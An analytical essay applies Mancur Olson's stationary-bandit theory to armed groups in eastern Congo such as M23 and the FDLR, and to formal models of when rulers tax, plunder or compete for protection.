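The NDC-R punished theft and sexual offences as well as tax evasion and spying, and it had an anthem and a logo. It ran campaigns to persuade villagers that its cause was just, and its general invoked the ancestors of the local ethnic group. On paper it had most of the features people expect of a small state, but a group's own documents are better evidence of what it taxed than of how fairly its courts treated people.

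### Which villages were better off

Sánchez de la Sierra could not measure incomes going back to 1995, so he asked about events that people remember, namely cattle purchases, weddings (expensive because the groom's family pays a bride-price) and newcomers moving to the village. He combined these into a welfare index and compared villages under different kinds of armed group with villages that had none. He measured the gains in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the index normally varies.

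He sorted the 615 cases of a stationary bandit in a village into four types. These include "external" groups, most of which represent foreign ethnic groups, as M23 does; regional militias, which began as popular movements elsewhere in the region; and village militias, which began in the village itself. He asked only in North Kivu whether people considered the group legitimate.

| Type of group | Share of cases | Households that saw it as legitimate | Years with a tax administration | Years with courts | Estimated effect on welfare |
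|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External group | 37% | 17% | 68% | 70% | No clear effect |
| Congolese army | 26% | 69% | 16% | 28% | +0.32 |
| Regional militia | 19% | 20% | 68% | 69% | +0.24 (both militias) |
| Village militia | 18% | 75% | 47% | 49% | +0.24 (both militias) |

Armed groups may choose villages that are already getting richer, which would make the groups look more helpful than they are. To account for this, he used the 2003 peace agreement, in which most of the large groups agreed to leave. He compared villages that had a militia in 2002 with villages that had no armed ruler, before and after the withdrawal. Having a militia raised the index by 0.71, and external groups again had no reliable effect. The method assumes that peace affected the two sets of villages differently only because the militias left. That is a strong assumption, since a village on a front line could gain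 more from peace than one that no group had chosen to occupy.

Sánchez de la Sierra's explanation is that militias and soldiers care somewhat about the welfare of the people they rule, and external groups care less. This goes beyond Olson, whose bandit cares only about revenue. But the militias' gains came mostly from regional militias, which only a fifth of households saw as legitimate. Village militias were much closer to their people but had no clear effect. He suggests they were too weak to protect anyone, and that outside organizations had set some of them up. He may well be right, but then the militias' strength explains at least as much as their concern for the people they rule.

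The army's figure is the largest gain in the table, but the evidence that a bandit produced it is the weakest. He counts soldiers as stationary bandits because many of them taxed people illegally for private gain, often under commanders they had followed as rebels. Soldiers still do this, and allAfrica's *Violence, Profit, and the Economy Sustaining Eastern Congo's Endless War* (2026) describes an army checkpoint that charges fifty cents for each bicycle carrying ore and takes at least $2,000 a day. But the soldiers serve an internationally recognized government, and their arrival may have helped a village in other ways, such as by giving it better access to markets the government controlled. The army was also absent in 2002, so the comparison based on the peace agreement cannot include it.

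External groups ran tax offices and courts far more often than the army did, but left people no better off. So the presence of these institutions is a poor guide to whether an armed group's subjects benefit. Even the favourable results compare villages that had an armed ruler with villages that had none and could be raided at any time, so they don't show that a militia governs as well as a working state would.

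### M23 as a government

M23 (the March 23 Movement) is one of the external groups in the dataset. It controlled about 69,000 civilians in 2012, according to Sánchez de la Sierra. It began its latest insurgency in 2021 and seized the coltan mines around Rubaya in April 2024, according to Kitco's *Congo rebel gains boost illicit mineral trade through Rwanda* (2025). In early 2025 it captured Goma and Bukavu, the two largest cities in the east. It now governs millions of people, and allAfrica reports that the group itself puts the number at 11 million.

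Coltan helped pay for this. UN experts estimated that M23 collected about $800,000 a month from the Rubaya trade, according to Belga's *M23 rebels tighten grip on Congo’s mineral wealth, says UN report*. But that is less than a dollar a year for each person M23 claims to govern. The group has since gained other mines, and the UN Group of Experts' *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2025) credits it with nearly half of South Kivu's coltan production. It still relies mainly on ordinary taxes, according to The New Humanitarian's reporting in allAfrica's *How Rwanda-Backed M23 Rebels Finance Their War in DR Congo* (2026). Drivers of trucks and motorbike taxis pay at checkpoints, shops pay to register, and traders pay tax on fuel, timber and charcoal crossing the border. Residents pay M23 for land titles. In some areas it makes them repair roads, unload trucks or give part of their harvest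 to its troops. It has also demanded tax on aid workers' salaries, according to The New Humanitarian's *M23 tax drive in DR Congo puts squeeze on aid groups* (2026).

M23 has also built courts, a police force and a customs service, and its leaders have told both the public and the UN experts' sources that they want to govern for the long term. Africanews (2026) reports that by June 2026 the experts had concluded that M23 no longer sought to rejoin the national army and wanted a "Federal Republic of Congo" with a new army under M23's command.

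So M23 has settled, but it is much less clear that its subjects have gained. A shop owner in Goma told The New Humanitarian that the economy was "even worse than before". The airport is closed, businesses have shut, and fighting keeps farmers from their fields. A man who had opened a drinks factory four years earlier said that M23's taxes had helped to put it out of business. Pascal Ndyanabo, an economist in Goma, said that firms can no longer negotiate payment in instalments. allAfrica's *M23 Fighters Abused Miners and Trafficked Gold and Coltan to Rwanda* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Amnesty International accused M23's fighters of abusing miners.

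This decline alone does not refute Olson. The Congolese government ordered the banks in rebel territory to close, and M23 has had little success setting up its own financial system, so it may have reason to revive trade but lack the means. It also has a war to pay for, and may value money now more than a factory's taxes in later years. Reporters' sources suggest that M23 does face the limit Olson described, since heavier taxes would close more businesses and shrink its revenue.

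Sánchez de la Sierra's results only partly fit M23. Coltan is the kind of wealth that should attract an armed group, and M23 did take the mines and tax their output. In the villages he studied, though, a higher coltan price led groups to neglect other taxes. M23 holds one of the world's largest coltan deposits and still taxes nearly everything, probably because it controls so much territory. A band of a hundred men can live off a roadblock, but coltan could not pay for an army and two cities. His finding that external groups brought no clear gain looks closer to what people in Goma describe, although one wartime case is weak support.

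Rwanda's part in the war makes M23 a poor match for a model with a single ruler. Rwanda denies supporting the group, but The New Humanitarian's reporters and the UN experts describe thousands of Rwandan soldiers fighting alongside it. The reporters also say that Rwandans command rebel operations. Behalal (2026), in *Violence for Sale*, calls M23 a proxy for the Rwandan state and argues that access to minerals and trade routes appears to drive its advances. If much of the profit from smuggled ore ends up in Rwanda, whoever receives it gains from a safe mine and an open road to the border, but very little from a drinks factory in Goma. M23 and its backer split the stake in eastern Congo's prosperity, so neither has as encompassing an interest as a single ruler would.

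M23 also has motives other than wealth. The New Humanitarian's *Why conflict mineral narratives don’t explain the M23 rebellion in DR Congo* criticizes reporting that treats the war as purely a fight over minerals. M23 has said that it is protecting Congolese Tutsi and that the government broke an earlier peace deal, and it has called for the president's removal. A group with these aims might have taken Goma even if there were no coltan mines nearby. Taxable wealth helps explain how M23 can afford to stay, but whether it can stay also depends on Rwanda's troops and on peace talks in which the government expects M23 to withdraw.

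## How insecure tenure turns rulers back to plunder

An armed group may gain more by stripping a territory than by taxing it if the group expects to lose control soon. If M23's leaders expected a peace deal to force them out of Goma next year, they would have little reason to leave its shops and factories with anything to tax. Olson thought that an autocrat with no reason to consider the future becomes a roving bandit again, even if he stays in one place.

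### When taxing pays better than seizing everything

Suppose an armed group controls a village whose people own 100 goats. It can seize them all, which yields *S* = 100 once and leaves nothing to collect afterwards. Or it can tax the village, taking *T* = 20 goats each year for as long as it keeps the village, since the remaining 80 breed back to 100 by the following year.

The value of the later payments depends on the group's patience and its security. The discount factor, *d*, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a gain one period from now is worth today, and *p* is the chance that the group keeps power from one period to the next. Next year's tax is then worth *d*·*p*·*T* today, the tax after that is worth (*d*·*p*)²·*T*, and so on. Together with this year's tax, the payments add up to *T*/(1 − *d*·*p*). Taxing pays at least as well as seizing everything if this sum is no smaller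 than *S*, which means that

*d*·*p* ≥ 1 − *T*/*S*

In the village, *d*·*p* has to be at least 0.8 for taxing to be worth as much as seizing everything. If *d* is 0.95, *p* has to be at least 0.842, so the yearly risk of losing power can be no more than about 16 percent. At a risk of 10 percent, the stream of taxes is worth 138 goats. At 25 percent it is worth 70, so the group does better to take all 100 now. Even a perfectly patient ruler (*d* = 1), as an AI might be, would gain by seizing everything if the yearly risk were above 20 percent.

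Real rulers can take amounts between 20 goats and 100. *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) models a bandit who decides each year how much wealth to leave behind to grow. The less likely he is to keep the village, the more he takes at once and the less he spends on courts and protection.

A ruler can also treat different kinds of property differently. Olson pointed out that a ruler who looks only one year ahead gains by taking any asset that is worth more than the tax it would yield that year. He would therefore seize a merchant's chest of silver before an orchard. By the same reasoning, even a secure ruler should seize the silver, since it yields no tax. He may hold back because other merchants would hide their silver or leave.

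Moneylenders were especially exposed, because a king could take over their loans and collect the debts himself. Yoram Barzel's *Confiscation by the Ruler* (1992) examines one such case, the rise and fall of Jewish lending in the Middle Ages. The English Crown protected Jewish lenders and taxed them, but in the thirteenth century its demands ruined many of them, and Edward I expelled the Jews from England in 1290. A short horizon explains at most a small part of the expulsion, because Edward had been king for almost eighteen years and had a son to succeed him. Earlier demands had left the lenders with little to tax, and many of Edward's Christian subjects wanted the Jews expelled. Parliament granted him a large tax at the time of the expulsion.

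### Succession and promises

An autocrat who wants his subjects to invest has to convince them that he won't take what they build. Olson argued that they can never fully believe him, because an autocrat can by definition overrule any judge who might hold him to his word. He may make the promise sincerely and still break it after a failed coup convinces him that he has a year left in power. Olson therefore thought his own account of the autocrat was too optimistic, because it assumed that rulers had long time horizons and that their subjects knew it. He thought rulers had confiscated property, left debts unpaid and debased coins almost too many times to count.

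Distrust can also bring about the seizure that people fear. Suppose frightened villagers neglect their animals, so the group can collect only 10 goats a year but could still seize 100. *d*·*p* must now be at least 0.9, so a group with the same patience will tax only if its yearly risk of losing power is below about 5 percent. A group facing a risk of 10 percent would therefore rob these villagers, although it would have taxed them if they had trusted it.

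Absolute rulers also struggle to settle who will succeed them. Anyone strong enough to install the next ruler could remove the present one, so an autocrat cannot safely let such a person or council exist. Olson thought this made dictatorships prone to succession crises. That risk may help explain why hereditary monarchy was so common, even though a king's son is hardly ever the most talented candidate. If everyone expects the son to succeed, a fight over the throne is less likely when the king dies. A king who cares about his son's revenue will also look beyond his own death, so the *p* that matters to him is the chance that his family keeps the throne. Olson concluded that subjects had good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king".

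A ruling party that expects to last can lengthen a ruler's horizon somewhat, as a dynasty does. In *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies*, Clague, Keefer and colleagues (1996), including Olson, cite Mexico, where each president served a single six-year term but the ruling party expected to stay in power much longer. They also doubt that old age shortens a ruler's horizon very much, because an American man of 80 can expect to live more than five years longer and most autocrats have more to fear from a coup.

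### How the FDLR went from taxing to pillaging

The FDLR (Democratic Forces for the Liberation of Rwanda) descends from soldiers and militiamen who carried out the Rwandan genocide of 1994 and fled into Congo. It had weak ties with Congolese villagers and a reputation for brutality, so any restraint it showed was probably not out of concern for their welfare. By 2009 it controlled nearly all of Basile, a chiefdom in South Kivu about as large as Rhode Island. It collected poll taxes, tolls and market taxes there, and it ran courts in 94 percent of its villages. In one area, the village chiefs had asked the FDLR's leaders for protection, and the group had sent five or six fighters to each village. Using the village histories from eastern Congo, Henn and colleagues estimated in 2021 that each year the group took about $500 in poll tax and $83 in pillage from each village.

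In March 2009, about 22,000 Congolese soldiers and 8,000 UN troops began an operation called Kimia II against the FDLR, which had 4,000 to 6,000 fighters. Congo's government had agreed to it as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, so conditions in Basile probably did not determine the timing. The fighters withdrew into the nearby Itombwe forest with little fighting. The army now held most of the villages, so the FDLR could no longer collect regular taxes. But the soldiers were often away or lived in distant barracks, so the FDLR could still come at night, take what it could in half an hour or an hour, and force villagers to carry the goods back to the forest.

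Henn and colleagues compared the change in attacks on the 18 villages they had surveyed in the FDLR's territory with the change in villages elsewhere. The yearly chance that the FDLR would attack a village to pillage it rose by 21 percentage points from a base of 6 percent. Other armed groups did not attack these villages more often. Henn and colleagues went back in 2022 for the final version of the paper, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, and found that the increase had lasted four to five years. After that, according to former fighters, the army's hold on Basile became firm enough to stop even the raids.

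The raiders mostly wanted goods. Attacks that villagers attributed to punishment rose by only 4 points, and attempts to retake territory did not rise. The FDLR used informants to find out who owned what, and it hit richer households harder. The families of officials and chiefs faced no clear extra risk. In interviews, 22 former FDLR members described 51 attacks and gave pillage as the motive for 42 of them.

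The final version also estimates what the FDLR gave up by not pillaging. A typical pillage brought in goods worth about $5,465, while all the taxes on a village came to about $17,900 a year, or $1,490 a month. The group therefore gained by taxing if it expected to stay more than 3.7 months. By the formula, ignoring impatience over so short a time, taxing brought in more as long as the risk of losing the village was below about 27 percent a month, so a group would have to be very insecure before it turned to plunder.

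That conclusion depends heavily on the size of the tax, and the estimate differs greatly between the two versions. The $500 figure covered only the poll tax, but in the final version that tax is about $44 per household, or nearly $12,000 for an average village. If the FDLR had collected only $500 a year, it would have needed eleven years of poll tax to match one pillage.

The test also has few treated villages, and all of them experienced the same event in the same area. In 2021, Henn and colleagues allowed for the possibility that something else had affected the whole chiefdom. The evidence for a rise in pillage-motivated attacks then fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), although a broader measure of pillage still met it.

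The FDLR also became poorer as its horizon shortened, and a group that has lost its income may rob people because it needs food. Henn and colleagues reply that poverty should have led to more attacks everywhere, but attacks rose only in villages where the group could seldom collect anything. This favours Olson's explanation, though not conclusively, since the villages the FDLR had lost were also close to its new camps, and its fighters knew them well. The study gives good evidence that the group pillaged because it could no longer tax, but it is less certain how much of the change came from a shorter horizon and how much from need.

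Even before the operation, villagers considered security effective in only 22 percent of the FDLR's villages, compared with 38 percent of villages elsewhere. About 6 percent of FDLR villages were attacked each year, compared with 12 percent elsewhere, but with so few villages that difference could be due to chance.

After the operation, state officers replaced the FDLR in collecting informal taxes, and they took less. Counting both taxes and theft, the average household's yearly losses to armed men fell by about $24 from $68. But the yearly chance of a kidnapping in a village rose by 23 percentage points from 6 percent, and the chance of a rape rose by 12 points from 4 percent. Few villagers would likely have accepted such an increase in violence to save $24 a year.

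The government had already tried negotiating with other rebels, and the 2003 Sun City peace agreement brought many of them into the national army. In the villages these groups had controlled, the government's share rose from less than 10 percent to 40 percent within three years, and violence fell. But in the following years officers led mutinies and new armed groups multiplied, some of which openly demanded government posts. Henn and colleagues suggest that people learned from the agreement that rebellion could win them a share of the state. The FDLR was not part of the deal, and other things changed in Congo over those years, so the two cases are not a clean comparison of force with bargaining. Still, both suggest that a government should be able to guard the people a bandit taxes before it ends his rule.

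### Longer rule and safer property

If security restrains bandits, property should be safer under autocrats who expect to last. Nobody can observe what a ruler expects, so Clague and colleagues used the time he had already been in power as a proxy. Between 1948 and 1982, the chance of a coup attempt was 32 percent in an autocrat's first year, 20 percent in his second, and below 10 percent in most years after the sixth. Many attempts fail, so the risk of losing power was lower. Even so, a ruler with the numbers in the goat example could easily have reason to plunder in his first year and to tax by his tenth.

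They attribute the fall in risk to how officers decide whether to obey. Each officer follows the ruler's orders if he expects the others to. At first nobody knows whether officers will obey a new ruler, but after some years people expect them to, and that expectation makes him powerful.

Clague and colleagues measured how safe property was by combining ratings sold to foreign investors with signs of people's trust, such as the share of money they kept in banks instead of in cash. They found that property and contract rights were more secure under autocrats who had ruled longer and in democracies that had lasted longer. A democratic leader may have only a few years in office, but courts that can make him leave on time can also stop him from taking people's property.

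Rulers might instead last longer because they protect property. Clague and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain their result, because an insecure autocrat can prolong his rule by seizing wealth to pay his soldiers, which would make long tenure look worse for property rights than it is. That is plausible for a ruler who depends on his army. But having few deep conflicts may both keep a country's rulers in power and keep property safe, however far ahead the rulers plan. Clague and colleagues controlled for income and growth, but this would not fully remove the problem.

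Polishchuk (2015) points out in *Ruling Elites' Rotation and Asset Ownership* that later studies disagree. Holcombe and Boudreaux suggested that an autocrat's longer tenure could go with better institutions, while Besley and Ghatak found that property tends to be less secure in countries where governments change less often. Besley and Ghatak's result covers both autocracies and democracies, and in democracies regular changes of government are often a sign that the law works.

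Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, found that Christian kings in Western Europe and Muslim rulers had reigns of similar length in the eighth century, but that the kings later ruled longer. They attribute this to the kings' reliance on local lords for soldiers, which gave the lords some power over them, whereas many sultans used armies of imported slaves. If they are right, accepting limits on his power may give a ruler reason to expect a longer reign, and some of the apparent benefit of long reigns may come from those limits.

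### Secure rulers who block development

Long rule can also be bad for an economy. In *The Dictator Effect*, Papaioannou and van Zanden (2015) found that dictators' long years in office were associated with slower growth, and they suggest that such rulers take more over time and favour a close circle of friends. This could be consistent with the work of Clague and colleagues, who gave much more weight to a ruler's first few years than to later ones. Property might become safer as the danger of a coup recedes, while a ruler whom nobody can remove might still harm the economy twenty years later.

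Robinson (2001), in *When is a State Predatory?*, models a danger that McGuire and Olson left out, which is that public spending can help a ruler's opponents to organize. Suppose that a ruling elite receives a share *a* of all output, and that one more unit of spending on infrastructure adds *m* units of output. It also raises the chance that the elite loses power by *q*. If *V* is how much better off the elite is in power than out of it, the elite stops spending when

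*a*·*m* = 1 + *d*·*q*·*V*

When *q* = 0, this is the reciprocal rule. Suppose that the elite receives half of output, that each ton spent raises the chance of losing power by one percentage point, that holding power is worth 100 tons more than losing it, and that *d* is 0.95. The right-hand side is then 1.95, so the elite rejects any project that adds less than 3.9 tons per ton spent, compared with two under the reciprocal rule alone. If *d* were only 0.5, the elite would accept projects that added 3 tons, and probably fewer, since a less patient elite would also value future power less. In this model, a more patient elite therefore provides fewer public goods.

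The effect is clear partly because infrastructure in the basic model lasts only one period, so a patient ruler gains nothing extra by building it. When Robinson lets it last into the next period, patience also gives the ruler a reason to build, and either effect can be larger.

Robinson's cases are hard to reconcile with Olson's theory. The Somoza family ruled Nicaragua from 1937 to 1979 and came to own about a third of the economy. In the earlier grain example, a group with that large a stake would govern as well as an ideal government. Yet Nicaragua's income per person grew by only 0.8 percent a year, the lowest rate in Latin America according to Robinson. Rafael Trujillo directly controlled about 85 percent of the Dominican economy but avoided building roads that would connect villages to it. Under François Duvalier, Haiti's road network shrank from 500 miles in 1959 to 370 ten years later.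 Under Mobutu, Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was left with only about 6,000 of the 90,000 miles of road it had at independence. Robinson argues that Mobutu saw roads as a way for citizens to organize against him.

Roads also fall apart when officials steal the repair money or don't know how to maintain them. Robinson sets this possibility aside by assuming that a state could build what it needed if its rulers wished. He also admits that a dictator who lasted for decades may have expected to fall at any moment, in which case Olson's theory would predict the same neglect. He thinks the histories show that the Somozas and Duvaliers felt secure for long periods, but because he chose notorious regimes, his cases don't show how often secure rulers neglect their roads.

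Nineteenth-century railways offer some evidence about rulers' motives. By 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometres of track and Russia had 501. Russia was much poorer, so the gap alone proves little. But the historians Robinson relies on describe officials in both Russia and the Habsburg Empire who feared that railways would spread revolution.

Rulers in South Korea and Taiwan also faced a threat of communist revolution, and they responded by redistributing land and promoting growth. Robinson attributes this to the countries' few natural resources and relatively well-educated people. A ruler who neglected the economy would have given up a lot of income and had no rich mines to live on instead. Redistribution also gave people less reason to revolt.

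The danger may grow as a country gets richer. In the model in *A Theory of Developmental Dictatorship* (Park 2024), a dictator invests heavily while his country is poor, because there is little to take and few people are educated enough to demand democracy. He cuts back once an educated middle class threatens him, and the further ahead he looks, the lower the level of development at which the economy settles. The paper's examples include South Korea's Park Chung-hee, whose government performed worse after he changed the constitution in 1972 to secure his long-term rule. But South Korea kept growing quickly, so it is a weak example of blocked development.

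*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2006) argues that rulers are most likely to block development when they face little competition but growth could still lead to their removal. A ruler with strong competitors risks being replaced if he holds the economy back, and a ruler whom nobody could replace has no need to do so. On this view, Trujillo and Mobutu could rule without their subjects' approval but were not secure enough to let them prosper.

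A longer horizon therefore helps most when a ruler is deciding whether to seize wealth that would otherwise grow back, as the FDLR was. It helps much less, and may even do harm, when he is deciding whether to build something that would make his subjects harder to control. The kind of wealth he taxes also matters, because a ruler who depends on farmers' harvests loses revenue when the roads decay, while one who lives off a mine beside an airstrip can neglect them.

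## What happens when several armed groups sell protection

Olson's theory starts after one bandit has beaten his rivals. In warlord China and eastern Congo, several armed groups were trying to live off the same people, and each had to spend part of what it took on keeping the others out. Most economic models of this situation predict worse outcomes than Olson's does. Competition between shops usually helps shoppers, but armed protectors often respond to competition just by spending more on soldiers.

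### What a fight over taxes costs

Suppose, as an illustration, that *n* lords fight over a territory that yields 60 tons of grain a year in tax. In the standard contest formula, each lord's share of the tax equals his share of total military spending. If he spends *x* and all the lords together spend *X*, he ends up with

60·*x*/*X* − *x*

One more ton spent on soldiers brings him 60(*X* − *x*)/*X*² tons of tax, so he keeps spending until the extra tax falls to one ton. If all *n* lords are alike, each spends 60(*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they spend 60(*n* − 1)/*n*.

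| Lords | Each spends | All spend | Each keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 48 | 2.4 |

If the two lords each spent one ton, they would still split the tax evenly, and each would be 14 tons richer. But if only one cut his spending to a ton, the other would take 56 of the 60 tons. The farmers pay 60 tons in every case. The example leaves out burned crops and dead farmers, and it treats the tax as fixed, although men who become soldiers stop growing crops.

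### When a standoff can last

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) asked when rivals can keep competing without any of them taking over. Each contestant in his model divides its effort between working the resources it holds and fighting to keep or extend them. He calls this anarchy, but it isn't chaos, because each side settles on a balance between working and fighting. Anarchy can last only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive.

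The standoff can last only with *m* below 1, where *m* measures how decisive fighting is. Suppose a side with *k* times as many fighters as the other wins *k*^*m* times as much land, and that land feeds the next year's fighters. If *m* = 1/2, a side with 10 percent more fighters wins only about 5 percent more land, so its lead shrinks. If *m* = 2, the same side wins 21 percent more land and can feed a still bigger army, so its lead grows until the other side has nothing.

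It may collapse before *m* gets that high. In the simplest case, with two equal sides, each puts the fraction *m*/(2 − *m*) of its resources into fighting. This fraction is a third when *m* is 1/2, but about 82 percent when *m* is 0.9, which may leave too little to live on.

Anarchy can break down into a hierarchy, which brings back Olson's single ruler, or into what Hirshleifer calls "amorphy", a formless scramble in which nobody holds resources securely enough to make their borders worth fighting for. Hirshleifer meant his analysis to apply widely, and his examples include Chicago gangs during Prohibition and male elephant seals. It explains when one contestant is likely to win, but the losers won't necessarily be better off under the winner.

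### Peace through poverty

People who have no ruler can also defend themselves. In *Organizing Violence*, Bates, Greif and Singh (2002) model two groups, such as clans, that each divide their time between work, military training and leisure. Each group sees how the other has spent its time, then decides whether to raid it.

Two groups would do best if both worked, rested and never trained to fight. This is hard to sustain, because each would have to leave the other's unguarded crops and cattle alone. If the groups meet year after year, fear of endless feuding can restrain them, but only if they are patient and there isn't too much to steal. Otherwise they can keep the peace either by working so little that neither has anything worth raiding, or by arming themselves and working more. Armed peace wastes effort on training, yet both groups may be better off than if they stayed poor. Bates and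 colleagues conclude that a society without a state may have to stay poor to keep the peace, or accept violence in order to prosper.

Their cases fit this pattern loosely. As demand for wool made land more valuable in thirteenth-century England, great landowners hired armed followers to defend their estates and seize more. In twentieth-century Kenya, Kikuyu families fought over land that had become valuable for growing coffee, at first through lawsuits in government courts and later through killings. Mau Mau rebels killed 32 white colonists and more than 2,000 Kikuyu. But both places had a government of some kind, so neither is a clear example of a society without a state.

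### Hiring a specialist in violence

Bates and colleagues then add a third player, a specialist in violence who produces nothing. Each group can pay him a share of its income as tax. He can protect property by punishing raiders and people who don't pay, or he can rob the groups himself. If he robs someone who has paid, both groups stop paying and arm themselves again. He has to live as a warlord, raiding people who are now poorer and better defended.

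The tax has to be high enough to make robbery unattractive, but not too high. Suppose two clans each produce 100 tons a year and pay a share *t* of it in tax, so the specialist collects 200*t*. A raid succeeds nine times in ten and costs him 9 tons. If order breaks down, he will make 10 tons a year as a warlord. His discount factor is 0.9, so an extra ton every year, starting next year, is worth 9 tons to him today.

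Robbing a clan that has paid would bring him 90(1 − *t*) − 9 tons on average. He resists the temptation if the taxes he would lose are worth at least as much:

9(200*t* − 10) ≥ 81 − 90*t*

This requires a tax of just over 9 percent. Now suppose that a clan refuses to pay. Punishing it would bring him 81 tons, but it would also end the arrangement. He will carry out the threat only if

9(200*t* − 10) ≤ 81

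which means a tax of at most 9.5 percent. Above that, he would rather forgive the clan and go on collecting taxes, and the clan knows it. The range is very narrow, and Bates and colleagues themselves call the conditions "knife edged".

If his discount factor fell to 0.5, perhaps because he expected a coup, the tax needed to keep him from looting would rise to about 31 percent. His subjects might rather defend themselves than pay that much. Better weapons for the specialist and a bigger harvest also raise the necessary tax, because both make looting more rewarding.

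Bates and colleagues think something like this happened in Liberia in the 1980s. Falling exports and the loss of American payments left the government short of revenue, and it printed money, which reduced the value of its soldiers' pay. Ordinary soldiers began to harass people, while officers forced foreign firms to take them on as partners. Citizens stopped paying taxes and arranged their own protection. In this account, the danger comes from taxes that are too low as well as from a short horizon.

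### When a king is worth having

Most farmers cannot threaten an army, so the next question is whether they gain from a ruler they cannot resist. Grossman's *Make us a king* (2002) takes its title from the Bible, where the people of Israel ask for a king even though the prophet Samuel warns them that a king will tax them for his own purposes.

Everyone in Grossman's model starts with the same resources and chooses to be a producer or a predator. Producers split their resources between making goods and guarding them. *θ* measures how effective predators are. Without a king, people switch occupations until both yield the same income. At that point there are *θ* predators for every producer, and each producer spends *θ* times as much on guarding as on production. If *θ* is 1 and everyone starts with 100 units of resources, half the people are predators. Each producer spends 50 units on guarding,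 makes 50 units of goods and loses half of them, so everyone ends up with 25.

Producers guard too little because each one considers only his own losses. If they all guarded slightly more, predators would earn less than producers, and everyone would give up predation. A state can force producers to guard more. If it served them, each would keep almost 50 units. But the king taxes them as heavily as he can without driving them to become predators, and he spends the revenue on guarding and on a ruling elite.

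The table works out Grossman's formulas for a starting endowment of 100. Output and the elite's income are per head of population.

| *θ* | Predators without a king | Output and income per person without a king | Output under a king | Each producer's income under a king | Elite's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 64 | 55.3 | 17.1 | 38.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 25 | 29.3 | 12.1 | 17.2 |
| 4 | 80% | 4 | 10.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

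A king raises output when *θ* is above about 0.62, but producers gain only when it is above about 3.02, the level at which three in four people would be predators without a king. Producers gain above that level partly because the king protects them from so many thieves, and partly because they could easily become thieves themselves, which limits how much he can take. Between these two values, the country produces more but its people are poorer, so a rise in output after a bandit settles down is weak evidence that his subjects have benefited.

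Grossman leaves out several things that would help producers, such as the king's roads and the producers' ability to hide income or overthrow him. He also leaves out wars with other states, which would hurt the producers. He suggests that each society may want a state to fight its battles, whatever other societies do, but that if states did nothing except fight, the average person would be better off in a world without states.

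In Moselle and Polak's *A Model of a Predatory State* (2001), a ruler who extorts taxes for his own ends can leave people with less output and lower welfare than either organized banditry or anarchy would. Even his ability to protect people can make them worse off, because he can raise taxes afterwards.

Suppose a farmer surrounded by bandits keeps 60 of the 100 sacks he grows, and could also make 60 by turning bandit. A king then hunts bandits so effectively that banditry brings in only 40. The king can now tax the farmer up to 60 sacks before the farmer would do better as a bandit. If he takes all 60, the farmer no longer fears robbery but keeps 40 sacks, 20 fewer than before. Yet this king looks like a ruler whom people hired to keep order.

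Moselle and Polak find that even a state still emerging from banditry can reduce output and welfare, and that a corrupt one that makes side deals with bandits is especially bad. They also argue that poverty may cause statelessness as well as result from it. Evidence from Congo fits this argument, since armed groups there settled at coltan mines when the ore became valuable enough.

The two models differ mainly in what gives the state its advantage. Grossman's state can make everyone contribute to guarding, while Moselle and Polak's has a special power to harm bandits. As Grossman describes their result, producers gain only if this power is large enough for the state to protect them, but not so large that they have no good alternative to paying whatever the state asks.

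### When anyone can become a lord

A king who makes a large profit will attract rivals. *The market for protection and the origin of the state* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2010) starts with peasants and bandits, as Grossman does, then adds one ruler and later many.

In the main example, a peasant who spends half his time guarding his crop keeps half of it. Suppose there are 1,000 people, and a peasant who farmed full time would produce one ton. Without a ruler, 500 people farm and the other 500 rob them. Each peasant spends half his time guarding, so together they produce 250 tons, and everyone ends up with a quarter of a ton.

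Now a single ruler arrives from outside and employs 30 elite retainers. Guards working together need less labor to protect crops than peasants working alone, so 194 guards can end all banditry. The other 776 people farm and produce 388 tons. But each farmer still spends half his time protecting his crop, now from the ruler, and still ends up with a quarter of a ton. The ruler keeps the entire gain of 138 tons.

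If anyone can become a lord, others will try to take a share of that gain. Each lord now needs guards against bandits and warriors against the other lords. The number of peasants he controls depends on his share of all the warriors, as in the contest over 60 tons. New lords keep arriving until a lord earns hardly more than a peasant. By then, total output has fallen back almost to 250 tons, because the former bandits are now guards, retainers and warriors. Konrad and Skaperdas call this a "tragedy of coercion".

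They also consider a ruler who is harder to resist than bandits. In one example, peasants respond by spending two-thirds of their time protecting what they grow. If the ruler employs 200 retainers, total output is 240 tons, which is less than under anarchy, and each person keeps only about 0.15 tons. The ruler still profits by about 92 tons. McGuire and Olson's autocrat would never choose this outcome if he could make people believe a promise to take less. The ruler in this model can't, because once the crop has grown, he will take whatever the peasants can't keep from him.

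As long as there are no lords, villages that protect themselves do better than any of these arrangements. They have to stay small, since people in a large village leave the guarding to others. But when there are lords nearby, a small village has to spend so much on defence that its people would be better off under a lord. Konrad and Skaperdas show this only for particular formulas, and they mention the city-states of ancient Greece and late medieval Italy as possible exceptions.

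The result for competing lords depends on two further assumptions. The first is that new lords can easily enter the market. If a lord needs a castle and years of training, a few established lords may keep making large profits, and output may stay well above its level under anarchy. The second is that fighting has diminishing returns, so no lord ever conquers all the others. If fighting were more decisive, as in Hirshleifer's unstable case, one lord would probably win and stop paying for warriors to fight his neighbours.

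### Fighting over land and competing for people

In these models, lords waste resources on fighting partly because peasants can't leave. Whoever wins the land gets the people on it, so lords compete by hiring warriors instead of offering lower taxes. Konrad and Skaperdas think this was usual for most of history, from Mesopotamia to feudal Europe.

If people can move, a lord can win taxpayers by charging them less. Suppose it costs two sacks of grain a year to protect a family, and two neighbouring lords each charge ten. If one lord cut his charge to nine, he would attract the other's families. The other would then have to charge less than nine, and so on until both charged little more than two. Each family would keep nearly eight more sacks a year. If the lords fought over the families instead, they would spend that grain on soldiers.

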